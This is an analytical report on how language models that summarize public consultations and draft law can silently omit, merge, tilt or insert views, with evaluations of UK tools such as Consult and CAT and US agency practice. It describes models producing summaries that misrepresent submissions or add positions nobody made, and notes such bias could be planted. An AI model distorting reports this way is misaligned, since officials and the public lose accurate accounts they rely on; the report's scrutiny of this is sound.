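# Hidden value injection when language models summarize consultations and draft legislation

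## What hidden value injection is, and where governments use language models

In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal or a set of questions and invites anyone interested to respond before it decides. A response from a person or organization is a submission, usually called a comment in US rulemaking. Large consultations draw tens or hundreds of thousands of submissions, many of them in free text, and somebody has to reduce them to something a minister or agency head can read. Civil servants and contractors used to do this by hand. Governments are now handing much of this work to language models, programs that have learned from very large collections of text to continue or answer whatever text a user gives them. They can also write the later papers, up to and including the draft law.

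Hidden value injection occurs when a model, without instruction, changes which views or policy choices a text carries, and the reader cannot see the change. It may be an accident, a by-product of the way the model compresses text, or someone may have planted it. It takes four forms:

- Omission: a view present in the submissions is absent from the output.
- Homogenization: distinct views or wordings merge into fewer, more similar ones.
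- Tilt: some views get more space, a kinder tone or greater accuracy than others.
- Insertion: the output contains a position or policy choice found in no submission or instruction.

The definition excludes much that people also complain about. If an official asks a model for the five most common themes, the official is responsible for leaving out the sixth. A minister who reads an argument and rejects it has made a policy choice. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish these cases from hidden value injection. In *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, Illingworth (2026) reports that young people at seven government-run events asked most often for labels on AI-generated content, and that the government's response never mentions labeling. Ministers may have considered the idea and dropped it, or a summary may have omitted it before it reached them, and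 the published response would look the same either way.

### Ten submissions and a faulty summary

Suppose a transport ministry proposes to lower the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 kilometers an hour, and ten people and organizations respond. (The example is invented.)

1. Parent: I support this. A car hit my daughter outside her school last year.
2. Resident: I support it only if you also build speed bumps. Signs alone change nothing.
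3. Cyclist: Yes please. I would finally let my children ride to school.
4. Care worker: I'm against it. I drive to fourteen clients a day and my employer doesn't pay for the time in between.
5. Bus company: We oppose the limit on bus routes. We would need two more buses to keep the timetable.
6. Resident: No. You have already decided, and this consultation is for show.
7. Doctor: I support it. I see what happens to pedestrians at 50.
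8. Shopkeeper: I'm against it. My customers will go to the retail park instead.
9. Volunteer firefighter: Your draft exempts fire engines, but we drive our own cars to the station when the alarm goes.
10. Resident: I don't mind either way, but the money would do more good spent on crossings.

A model returns this summary:

> Respondents broadly welcomed the lower limit. Parents and doctors gave compelling accounts of the injuries it would prevent, and families looked forward to cycling with confidence. Some respondents raised concerns about longer journeys. Respondents favored a phased introduction, starting with the streets around schools.

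The summary omits the firefighter, the resident who thinks the ministry made up its mind beforehand, and the condition about speed bumps, so a conditional supporter becomes a plain one. It homogenizes the care worker's unpaid minutes and the bus company's two extra buses into "longer journeys", which hides that the first problem needs a remedy about pay and the second an exemption for certain roads. It tilts toward the supporters, who get most of the space and the word "compelling" while the opponents share one flat sentence, even though four respondents are in favor, four are against and two take no side. The phased introduction is an insertion, since nobody proposed it.

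Nothing in the paragraph reads like a mistake, so an official who had not seen the ten submissions would have no reason to doubt it and might well find the phased introduction sensible. Anyone can check this summary against the ten submissions in two minutes, which would be impossible with 50,000.

### From submissions to draft law

Officials produce several texts between the public's consultation responses and the final law, and a language model can help write each of them.

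| Step | What it consists of | Where a model can act |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | The public's own words | Respondents may write with a model; officials may use one to find duplicates |
| Themes | A list of topics or arguments for each question | The model proposes the list (theme generation) |
| Counts | How many submissions raise each theme | The model assigns each submission to themes (theme mapping) |
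| Summary | Prose for officials, ministers and the public | The model writes some or all of it |
| Policy decision | A choice by a minister or agency head | The model may prepare the briefing and the options |
| Drafting instructions | The document in which policy officials say what the law should do | The model may write it or fill its gaps |
| Draft text | The bill, regulation or rule | The model may write clauses |

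In Britain and many other countries, specialist lawyers in a drafting office carry out the last step, turning policy into legislative text. In US rulemaking, the agency instead publishes a proposed rule first, takes comments on that text and then writes the final rule.

Errors at one stage of this chain carry through to the later stages. If no theme on the list covers volunteers who answer emergency calls, theme mapping can only put the firefighter's submission in a residual category, and a summary written from the counts will omit the point. The minister then cannot decide the issue, the instructions leave it out, and the drafting lawyers, who work from the instructions, produce a law under which volunteers are fined for speeding on their way to a fire. Officials can go back to the original submissions at any stage, but a fluent summary gives them no reason to do so.

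Omission and homogenization probably occur mainly in the early steps of the chain, where a model condenses a lot of text into a little. Insertion is probably more common later, when the model expands a page of policy into many pages of law and has to fill in exceptions, penalties and dates.

### Who uses what

The best-documented deployments are British. Consult, a tool built by the Incubator for AI in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), proposes themes for officials to edit, then sorts responses under them. Its first live test, in February 2025, was on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Later that year it processed over 50,000 replies to the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry. The UK government drew on that review when it decided to abolish Ofwat, the industry's regulator. Horton (2025) reports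 in *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that grouping thousands of free-text answers into themes took about two hours.

The UK Government's *Innovation and prototyping*, a page of its digital roadmap, reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. In July, the registration page, the UK Government's *Consult* (2026), stated that demand exceeded capacity. The tool is attractive because it could reduce the manual analysis of consultations, which the UK Government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* puts at 75,000 working days a year, at a cost of £20 million.

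The most prominent use of Consult so far was in "Growing up in the online world", a consultation on children's use of social media, games and chatbots that ran from March to May 2026. It drew 116,211 responses by several routes. According to DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026), 24,534 of these answered the full questionnaire, and Consult analyzed their free-text answers using themes that officials had reviewed. Officials read 279 emails individually because many came from organizations with detailed evidence. A ban on social media for under-16s followed and is due to take effect in spring 2027.

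The Department for Transport built a separate system, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The department runs around 55 consultations a year. It had used CAT on 200,000 responses, totalling more than eight million words, in live pilots by the time of its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). CAT runs on Google's Gemini models. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* lists the Integrated National Transport Strategy and the rules for booking driving tests among CAT's uses.

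Canada's federal innovation department used several language models, including Canadian ones, to process responses to a consultation on the national AI strategy. It had collected over 64,600 responses from 11,383 people across 26 questions, and had people review the models' results at multiple stages. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) later audited two of the published summaries and found that they badly under-represented sceptics of AI.

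In the United States the use of software on comments is older and more scattered. Cary Coglianese, who teaches regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that agencies have been analyzing comments with AI for years; before that, contractors did the work. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, survey the current tools:

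- The Department of the Interior has a Public Comment Analysis Tool, PCAT, which appears in the federal government's 2024 inventory of AI uses.
- The Department of Justice has Docketscope, which detects duplicate and computer-generated comments, clusters the rest by topic and picks out the substantive arguments.
- The Department of Energy's PermitAI extracts points from comments in environmental reviews.

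More agencies are adopting these tools. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported in August that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and that the Department of Transportation sorts comments with AI agents. An abstract entitled *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* says that at least ten agencies use language models on comments. That figure is hard to check, and some of the tools counted may not be language models, since the earlier ones relied on older techniques for classifying text. Kim and colleagues experimented on the commercial models underlying PCAT and Docketscope because, they note, outside researchers cannot test the tools themselves. Some agencies are also moving towards using language models to draft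 rules. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) cites reports that the Department of Transportation planned to have Gemini write proposed rules.

Australia has been more cautious. In a project that began in 2024, its government used AI to help summarize a consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings. Staff removed identifying details first, respondents could opt out, and people still read every submission and checked the model's output against it, according to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026). These checks give up much of the saving from using AI.

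### What the law requires

A faulty summary can be a legal problem as well as a political one, because in many settings the government has a duty to consider what people tell it.

In the UK the duty comes largely from case law. In 1985 a High Court judge quashed a decision by Brent, a London borough, to close two schools, because it had consulted the parents improperly. The case, *ex parte Gunning*, gave its name to four requirements. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014), the judge took them from the submissions of counsel, Stephen Sedley. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and allow adequate time. Finally, the product of consultation must be "conscientiously taken into account", in the wording that the UK Supreme Court quotes in its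 press summary of a later case. This fourth requirement is the one that bears on summaries, because a decision-maker can hardly take into account an argument that is missing from the summary they read.

In that later case, *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court endorsed the Gunning requirements. Central government had abolished a national benefit that relieved poorer households of council tax, a local property tax, and had told councils to design their own schemes with about 10% less money. Haringey, another London borough, proposed to pass the whole shortfall on to working-age claimants, who would lose roughly a fifth of their relief. It delivered a booklet and questionnaire to some 36,000 households. The booklet presented the loss as the inevitable result of the government's cut and did not mention that the council could instead have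 raised council tax, reduced services or drawn on its reserves of £76.8 million.

The court found the consultation unfair. According to the summary in the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), fairness required the council to mention briefly the alternatives and why it had rejected them, because this particular duty was meant to let the public take part in the decision.

*Moseley* concerned what the council told the public, so it does not settle how closely an authority must read the replies. Haringey received 1,251 questionnaires and 36 letters and emails. At least ten responses suggested cutting services to meet the shortfall, and at least eleven suggested raising council tax. On those minimum figures, each idea appeared in just under 1% of responses, and a list of the most common themes would probably have contained neither. Yet the consultation was unlawful because the council's booklet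 left out alternatives that included these two.

US law has a similar requirement in the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. An agency must consider the comments it receives and respond to the significant ones, or a court can strike the rule down as arbitrary. In a passage that an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation cites, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia added that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may itself breach the duty to consider comments. The court was writing about staff, but its reasoning seems to apply equally to summaries written by a machine. The word "severely" still leaves agencies considerable room to rely on summaries that are less skewed. Former federal officials told Lee that courts may overturn rules made with AI, partly because agencies have to show reasoned decision-making and generally cannot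 explain how a model reached its result.

The British government has not settled its own position. *Consult*, DSIT's transparency record for the tool from May 2025, mentions legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that all responses are "appropriately read and considered", and says the team was working through them with lawyers. No court appears to have decided whether a response counts as read when only a model has processed it.

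One dispute came close to raising this issue. In March 2026 two fathers threatened to take DSIT to the High Court over "Growing up in the online world". According to GB News' *Keir Starmer's social media ban plans could be derailed*, their first letter objected on privacy grounds that parents and children who used the shorter surveys had to accept terms allowing the survey company to share their data with firms such as Meta and Google. By April they also argued that summarizing the responses with AI risked bias and created conflicts of interest, as MLex's *UK tech minister could face challenge over AI use in online safety* (2026) reported. According to City AM's *Starmer targets social media giants as Kendall faces AI legal threat*, the conflict was that the analysis could draw on models from Meta, Google and X, which the proposals would regulate. A possible conflict is not evidence that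 any model distorted the analysis, and the campaigners do not seem to have offered such evidence. The consultation closed on schedule in May, the government published its response in August, and there is no reported judgment on the AI complaint.

### Consultations are not polls

People who respond to a consultation select themselves. They have heard about it, care enough to write, and know how to deal with government. Counts of their answers therefore don't measure public opinion as a poll with a representative sample would, and they shouldn't be treated as the consultation's main product. DSIT's summary of the online safety consultation states that such exercises "are not representative polls" and notes that parents and children from lower socio-economic backgrounds were under-represented among respondents.

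The same document reports that 52% of those who answered the full questionnaire chose the most negative option, that the risks of social media for children strongly outweigh the benefits. The share was 72% among parents and, judging from the published totals, about 35% among everyone else. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many parents responded. DSIT commissioned separate panel surveys of parents and of children, with samples designed to be representative of the country.

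Organized campaigns distort the totals further. Of the 116,211 responses, 33,141 were campaign emails with identical or nearly identical wording. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), which gives these figures, describes such emails as a measure of how many people the organizers can mobilize, so it reports them separately.

A consultation can be a good way to find arguments and facts that officials did not have. Once one person has pointed out that volunteer firefighters drive their own cars, a thousand more saying so would add little. Kim and colleagues write that US agencies likewise look to the quality of the arguments and the diversity of perspectives, regardless of the number of comments. In its summaries of the emails, DSIT sometimes highlighted a point made by a single respondent so that policy-makers would consider it.

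Counts show which concerns are widespread among respondents, and a minister may reasonably want to know that. But they are a poor guide to what a summary can leave out. DSIT's scale uses "very few" for any theme that appears in up to 5% of responses. On a question with 20,000 answers, "very few" could describe a complaint made by a thousand people or a flaw in the draft that only one person noticed.

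## Building the list of themes

Someone has to write a list of themes before anyone can count how many responses raise each one. Social researchers traditionally read a sample of responses, note each point, group the points into themes and stop when further reading turns up nothing new. Guidance at the Department for Transport recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses. The researchers then read the rest and record which themes each response mentions.

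Language models can now both generate themes and map responses to them, but mistakes in the themes limit what the mapping can achieve. For instance, if no theme covers the volunteer firefighter's point, the model may file it under journey times, where it becomes one more complaint about delay. Even perfectly accurate mapping will not recover the original point.

Lists made by hand from a sample of responses can also miss rare points. If one respondent in a thousand makes a point, a sample of 200 has about an 18% chance of including it. A model that reads every response should do better with rare points, provided the later steps keep what it finds.

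### How Consult makes its list

The Incubator for AI describes Consult's method as topic modelling, a general name for techniques that find recurring subjects in a collection of texts. In practice Consult sends a language model a chain of prompts. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o when DSIT published its record of the tool in May 2025, and the code is open to anyone as a software package called *ThemeFinder*. For each consultation question, the steps are:

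1. The model expands the question with background on what the government proposes.
2. It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It reads the responses in batches, sorted by those labels, and lists the topics in each batch.
4. It combines the lists from all the batches, removing duplicates and merging similar topics.
5. It rewrites the remaining topics in neutral language.
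6. Officials review the themes, change them and sign them off.
7. The model maps every response to the themes on the final list.

DSIT had tried an older program, BERTopic. Users often found its topics hard to understand and could not easily replace them with their own list. It was also difficult to assign several topics to one response, and there was no simple way to give the program the context of the consultation.

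Step 4 merges topics into what DSIT calls "a much smaller master list", so some homogenization is intended, and an official could not use a list of 400 topics. But whether two topics are similar enough to merge can depend on the policy. The care worker's unpaid travel time and the bus company's two extra buses are both about slower journeys, so a model without information about the available remedies could reasonably combine them. ThemeFinder also has an optional step that reduces the list to a target number. If the responses contain twenty distinct arguments and the user asks for twelve themes, the model has to merge or drop some.

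DSIT gives "freedom of choice" and "descriptive food labelling" as possible topics for a consultation on advertising unhealthy food. Neutral wording like this keeps the list from taking sides, but it also puts opposite arguments under one heading. "Journey times" would cover both the people who fear long delays and those who think the delay would be trivial, so a reader would need the agree/disagree labels to tell them apart.

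DSIT tested theme generation on synthetic data. It invented personas, generated responses from them with known themes, and checked whether Consult recovered those themes. It concluded that the list was representative and that spelling and grammar errors did not affect it. Using synthetic data is a sensible way to get a known answer, but it probably makes the test easy. In *MIMDE* (2024), Francis and colleagues tried 20 language models on a similar task, and according to the Department for Transport, the models performed much better on synthetic responses than on human ones. According to its page, the ThemeFinder package is an incubation project and is not recommended for critical work.

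### What officials can change at sign-off

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of sign-off, from the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Four policy officials received a short list of themes for each question, the longer list from before the final merging, and some example responses. They could ask to merge or split themes, add new ones, and edit names and descriptions. An engineer then made the changes, using Consult to keep the tone neutral and find new examples. The group repeated the process until everyone agreed.

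The officials used these powers to fit the list to the decisions they had to make. They split a theme covering all "protected characteristics" (traits such as age, disability and race on which British equality law forbids discrimination) into a separate theme for each. They liked starting from themes drawn from the responses because this kept them from projecting their own preconceptions. But the work was hard and did not get easier with practice. They felt the list had to be perfect because they could not edit the themes after signing off. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations.

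The officials first saw three example responses per theme, then got ten after asking for more. The examples let an official judge whether a theme fairly describes the responses under it, but they are little help in finding responses that fit no theme.

Such responses came to light later, when six reviewers checked Consult's mapping of every response. They added the label "Other", meaning a reason that no listed theme covered, to 14% of responses. They used it 793 times, whereas Consult had used it 47 times. In about a third of these additions, the reviewer was replacing the label "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded no reason where the reviewer saw one. Some of the 793 uses did not reflect a missing theme, because reviewers also used "Other" for negative responses and sometimes overlooked a theme already on the list. Even so, without the check the results would have suggested that almost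 everything the public said fitted the list.

When the reviewers reread these responses, they felt that the original long list had covered most of them. Consult had found the points, but they were lost later, when either the model merged themes or officials edited them. The reviewers advised other departments to trust the model's themes more and change them less. Makinson and colleagues suggest starting sign-off from the long list and giving officials better tools to cut it down. This seems the better lesson, because officials would see each theme before it is removed.

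Later evaluations found fewer gaps. For the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence, the figure comparable to Scotland's 14% was around 12%, according to the Department for Transport. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) of a consultation on disability benefits reports that reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses. It reasonably infers that the list missed no common theme. But 4.5% of the 70,738 responses checked is about 3,200 substantive answers that fit no theme on the list, and the percentage does not show whether any of them contained something a minister needed to know. The rate was almost the same for people who reported a disability (4.41%) and people who did not (4.39%), so the list does not seem to have served disabled respondents worse.

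Officials began generating those themes before the consultation closed, which risked missing issues people raised in the final weeks. After it closed, a reviewer checked 200 responses to each of the 17 questions, and the mapping still agreed well with human judgment. This makes it unlikely that a major new theme appeared late, but 200 responses per question are too few to draw the same conclusion about rare themes.

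A theme can also be approved and then left out of the published summary. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which used Consult to help identify themes, asked people which outcome of the water system mattered most to them. It received 361 written answers from people who chose "other", but its published summary gives only the top five themes, from nationalization (19% of answers) down to regulation and accountability (9%). The five percentages add up to 65, so at least a third of the answers raised none of these themes. The Commission's policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups, which gave these organizations some protection that members of the public who wrote in the "other" box did not have.

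### How CAT makes its list

The Department for Transport's tool, CAT, begins in a similar way, with the responses and some background on the consultation. Several "analysts" then identify themes independently. Each analyst is a separate run of a language model over the same responses, in batches and in a new random order. The shuffling matters because models can handle the same text differently depending on its position in a long input. The runs produce many duplicates, but together they find a wider variety of themes than one run would. Another series of prompts merges the themes into a single list, with a title and description for each.

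Users can ask for separate lists of themes from different groups, such as those who agree and those who disagree, or organizations and members of the public. This should help keep a small group's concerns from being overlooked. CAT also keeps an audit trail, with a comment explaining why the model created or merged each theme. Users liked being able to trace a final theme back to the analysts' original ones. Anyone who checks the trail can see homogenization at this step, but the explanations come from a model and may not describe the real cause of its choices.

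Alongside the main themes, CAT extracts what the department calls golden insights, which are points that only a few respondents make but that matter for the policy. The firefighter's point would be one. Golden insights are meant to keep the rare arguments that a list of common themes drops. In the consultation on booking driving tests, where each question drew about 25,600 responses on average, the final lists averaged 16 main themes and 64 golden insights per question. However, the model still selects which rare points are relevant to policy, which is a value judgment. Some users also wanted clearer guidance on how a golden insight differs from a main theme.

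People then review the list. They read a random sample of responses, the size of which depends on the consultation, and compare it with CAT's themes, writing a comment to justify each theme they keep or change. Users reported spending an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses. They can:

- remove a theme they consider unimportant for the policy
- reword a theme
- merge themes that overlap, or split one that is too broad
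- add a theme that is evident in the responses but missing from the list
- refine or drop golden insights.

By reading a random sample of responses, reviewers can spot omissions that example responses would not reveal, and can also catch insertions. Users found cases where CAT had misread the sentiment of responses or reported themes that the responses did not support. Often, though, they were choosing between defensible lists. Some struggled to decide whether accessible travel should be one theme or a separate theme for each mode of transport.

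Removing themes requires some care, because a minister who sees only the final counts cannot tell that a deleted theme ever existed, and the officials who deleted it may have worked on the proposal that respondents are criticizing. The deletion is not hidden value injection, however, since an official chose to treat the theme as unimportant.

### How many themes CAT finds

The department measured recall, the share of human-identified themes that CAT also found, in two ways.

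The blind evaluation used 11 questions with about 9,100 responses. Human analysts had listed 165 themes in total without seeing CAT's output. CAT found 124 of them, or 75%, and its recall on individual questions ranged from 57% to 85%. Only three of the questions came from a real government exercise, the call for ideas on the Integrated National Transport Strategy. Researchers had paid online participants to answer the other eight.

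Precision, the share of CAT's themes that matched a human one, was 50%. The department offers three explanations for an unmatched theme: the analysts missed it, they saw it but thought it minor, or CAT made it up. The first two would be harmless or even useful, but the third is insertion. The department cannot say how often each occurred, because another language model decided which themes matched.

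In the live pilots, recall was 90% both for the 480 main themes, which covered 32 questions, and for the 749 golden insights. The reviewers started from CAT's list and corrected it, and the department then compared the two versions. A theme counted as missed only if a reviewer added it. In a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, for example, the reviewers kept every main theme CAT had proposed and added more, for a total of 13 themes and a recall of 77%.

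Much of the gap between 75% and 90% probably comes from this difference in method. The department acknowledges the risk of anchoring, in which people who begin with a finished list tend to stay close to it. The reviewers also read only a sample, so a theme missing from both CAT's list and the sample would not have lowered the score. The blind test was stricter, and perhaps too strict in one respect. Two analysts can divide the same responses differently, yet a theme that CAT had split or merged could count as missing. On some older consultations, human analysts had used headings as broad as "Benefits (general)" where CAT listed the benefits separately.

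The tool also improved between pilots. Reviewers added no main themes on the driving-test consultation or a call for evidence on net-zero ports, where the tool used upgraded models and methods. But these improvements can't explain the whole difference between blind and live results, because recall also differed within the transport strategy, which appears in both evaluations. It averaged 75% on the three blind questions and 84% on the nineteen live ones.

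The 75% is therefore the better estimate of what CAT finds unaided, and the 90% mostly shows how much of CAT's list reviewers accepted. Neither figure measures how complete the list is after review. The department writes that with human review the probability of finding every main theme "approaches 100%". But its live evaluation used the reviewed list as the correct answer, so it could not have detected a theme that both CAT and the reviewers missed.

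This matters most for golden insights. If ten people out of 25,600 make a point, a reviewer who reads 100 responses has about a 4% chance of seeing it. On the driving-test consultation, CAT's recall for golden insights was 100%, which means reviewers added none, but they had little chance of finding any that CAT had missed. The blind evaluation does not show whether CAT missed any either, because it counted rare themes together with main ones.

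The list of themes looks less settled than a single percentage implies. The department found that small changes in the prompts altered the results, and it had to rework and re-test the prompts whenever it changed models. It also acknowledges in its evaluation that it did not test theme generation for bias, although it did check whether mapping was less accurate for some demographic groups.

The department also compared CAT's approach with methods that split each response into separate points, grouped the points statistically and had a model name each group. It preferred to use language models throughout because recall was more consistent and the approach was more flexible. The best alternative had found 81% of themes with 77% precision, both higher than CAT's blind scores. The evaluation does not list the questions used in those early tests, so the figures may not be comparable, but they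 do not show that the chosen method was clearly better.

### How missing themes affect the counts

Most published scores for theme mapping don't measure whether the list of themes is right. In CAT's blind mapping test, for instance, humans wrote the themes and the model only assigned responses to them.

Francis and colleagues, some of whom later built CAT, had a model generate the themes and map the responses to them without that help. They compared the result with a dataset in which humans had done both. The best F1 score was 0.45 out of 1. The Department for Transport explains that a theme the model missed at the start could never be assigned to a response, so errors in the list carried over into the mapping. Each of the 20 models found between 46% and 80% of the human themes.

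If a tool finds 75% of the themes and then recognizes 90% of the responses that mention them, it records about two-thirds of the mentions that human analysts would have recorded, assuming all themes are equally common. In practice a model probably misses rare themes more often, so it would miss less than a third of all mentions but a larger share of the unusual arguments.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would very likely score higher. Human review of the list is also meant to stop its errors from carrying into later steps. Still, a department that quotes only a mapping score leaves out the errors in the list.

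### When models disagree about what a comment says

The comparisons so far have used a list made by people as the standard. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how far models agree with each other, using 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about SNAP, the program that helps people on low incomes buy food. The rule set out what range of food a shop must stock to accept SNAP benefits, and affected about 260,000 retailers.

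The researchers gave the comments to four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. For each comment, a model had to state whether the writer supported or opposed the rule and name the main argument in one or two words. The researchers tried five wordings of this prompt, one of which told the model to act as a senior policy analyst.

The models identified support and opposition with an average accuracy of 93% to 96% on 150 comments that the team had labeled by hand, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. Their themes were less consistent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced well over 200 different themes on average, compared with 162 for Llama and 137 for Mistral. Two runs of the same model with different prompts had few labels in common, and runs of different models had even fewer. The choice of model therefore seems to affect the list more than the wording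 of the prompt does, although the comparison counted only identical labels and so partly reflects word choice.

To compare the models on each comment, the team took the theme each model chose most often across its runs as that model's vote, and sorted the comments into four types. The team then repeated this with a fixed list of 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed in 2018 from a sample of the same comments, this time running each model ten times.

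| Type | What the four votes look like | Free choice of theme | List of 17 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All four models choose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Binary split | The models choose two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Deep disagreement | The models choose three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Stance disagreement | The models disagree on whether the comment supports the rule | 6.3% | 8.7% |

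When the models could choose any theme, all four agreed on only 18 of 1,260 comments. The list raised that to 377. Even with the list, the models matched the team's category in only 41% to 70% of the 150 hand-labeled comments, while their accuracy on support and opposition stayed above 90%. Mistral was the most accurate of the four on stance in the first exercise but the least accurate on themes in the second. An agency that tested models only on telling supporters from opponents could end up with the worst one for sorting arguments.

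### Does a fixed list settle the disagreement?

Najera and colleagues argue that the expert list suppresses disagreement without resolving it. The comments are the same in both exercises, and many make several arguments at once. One convenience store worker wrote that the shop already stocked more fresh food than before, that SNAP customers were not its only customers, that the government should not dictate how many units to display, and that the surplus would spoil. The list has separate categories for perishability, the cost to businesses and the rule's definitions. A model may choose only one, so the count will include only one of the worker's arguments. This comment remained a case of deep disagreement even with the list.

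However, much of the original disagreement was probably about wording. The researchers print one comment as an example of deep disagreement, with the labels the four models gave it under all five prompts. All twenty labels contain "access" or "accessibility" ("Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns", "Food Access" and so on). A few may mark a real difference, but most officials would put nearly all of them under one heading. For comments like that, a shared list does resolve some of the disagreement, and the 1.4% figure exaggerates how differently the models understood the public.

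The low accuracy on themes also deserves less weight. The 17 categories include "Nutrition", "Health" and "relationship between nutrition and health", as well as both "Food access" and "Access to Healthy Food". Two careful people could easily differ over which applies, and the scoring gave credit only for an exact match. Each category also belongs to one side, seven in support and ten opposed, so a model that picked a category also picked a stance. This may be why disagreement about stance rose slightly when the list was added.

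The list seems both to remove differences of wording and to hide that some comments make several points. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, because it always allowed only one theme per comment. Consult and CAT allow several themes per response, so they should lose less. They still depend on a single list, and the officials who approve it normally see only the version that one tool produced.

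The study is also limited to one technical rule. Of the 1,260 comments, 475 were near-copies of nine campaign letters, so the percentages depend heavily on how models handled those letters. The study measured accuracy against a single reading of 150 comments.

In a smaller exercise, the models and one human annotator independently labeled 40 comments, split evenly among the four types. Each then saw the models' labels and could revise their own. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed 9 of their 40 labels, Mistral and Llama each changed 17, and the annotator changed 21. In 12 of those 21 cases, the annotator adopted an idea already among the models' labels, and in the other 9 chose a new one. For example, after reading a passage that one of the models had quoted from a dietetics intern's comment about families who cannot afford healthy food, the annotator decided the first label was too narrow and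 replaced it with one about population health, which no model had proposed.

This suggests that seeing several readings can help a reviewer reconsider, as Najera and colleagues hope, but the team did not measure whether the revised labels were better. Deciding which labels counted as new also took some judgment. Llama's share of new ideas was 50% when software grouped the labels, and 30% after the researchers merged some of the groups by hand. The study had only one annotator, so a second person might have disagreed with the first as much as the models did.

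## Assigning responses to themes and counting them

Once officials have approved the list of themes, the model assigns each response to any number of them. Adding up these assignments produces the counts that officials later quote, such as the share of respondents who mentioned cost. The model makes a small omission if it overlooks a point in a response, and a small insertion if it credits someone with an argument they never made. One such error among 50,000 responses hardly matters, but a model that keeps making the same error will change the counts.

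### How the score works

Researchers evaluate mapping by comparing the model's themes for each response with a person's. Suppose the model assigns themes A and B, and a reviewer assigns A, B and C. Both of the model's themes are correct, so its precision is 1. It found two of the reviewer's three themes, so its recall is 2/3. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

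The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high score by assigning every theme to every response. The evaluators calculate F1 for each response and average the scores, which stops long responses with many themes from dominating the result.

The average score hardly changes when the model misses a rare view. Suppose ten of 10,000 respondents make an unusual point alongside a common one, and the model's only error is that it never assigns the unusual theme. Those ten responses score 0.67 each, so the average falls only from 1 to 0.9997, even though the theme is missing from the results.

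### The Consult evaluations

The largest published test of Consult's mapping used *Pathways to Work*, the 2025 consultation on disability benefits by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The Incubator for AI had 125 people review 87,738 responses to 17 questions. They checked Consult's themes for 17,000 of these with two reviewers per response. After policy experts gave further feedback on the list of themes, the reviewers checked the remaining 70,738 with one reviewer per response.

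The single reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and Consult's F1 score against the reviewers' themes was 0.816. When two people checked the same response, they chose exactly the same themes 65% of the time, with an F1 of 0.710. The single reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so by their standards Consult assigned too few.

| Consultation | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, between people | Responses left unchanged |
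|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured | 60% |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups of reviewers) | 0.74 | Not given |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 | 73% |

In Scotland each response had only one reviewer, so Makinson and colleagues took their human benchmark from an earlier, unpublished test in which two people agreed with an F1 of 0.81. Consult's 0.76 is slightly below that, but would have been above the 0.710 from the disability benefits consultation. Agreement between people varies with the topic, the list of themes and the reviewers' training, so whether Consult scores above the human benchmark depends partly on which reviewers it comes from.

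### Does Consult match people?

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult maps themes at least as well as a human process does, and the UK Government has publicized a similar claim. The evidence is weaker than the scores make it look, because reviewers in the Scottish and disability benefits evaluations saw each response with the themes Consult had chosen already ticked, and changed the ticks they disagreed with.

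This gives Consult an advantage even if the reviewers are careful. Suppose Consult ticks themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Consult has an F1 of 0.8 against each reviewer, but the reviewers have an F1 of only 0.67 against each other, because they share two of the three themes each chose. Consult appears to agree with the reviewers more than they agree with each other, although both thought it had missed a theme. Reviewers may also accept a tick they would not have made on their own.

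The two F1 scores in the disability benefits evaluation also come from different phases, and the themes may have changed in between. An annex on responses from a campaign website suggests that this could affect the scores considerably. The campaign asked its own questions, including what losing Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for disabled people, would mean for the respondent. When two reviewers checked each response, Consult's F1 scores against them were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. Consult scored 0.86 on a further 500 responses per question, each checked by one reviewer.

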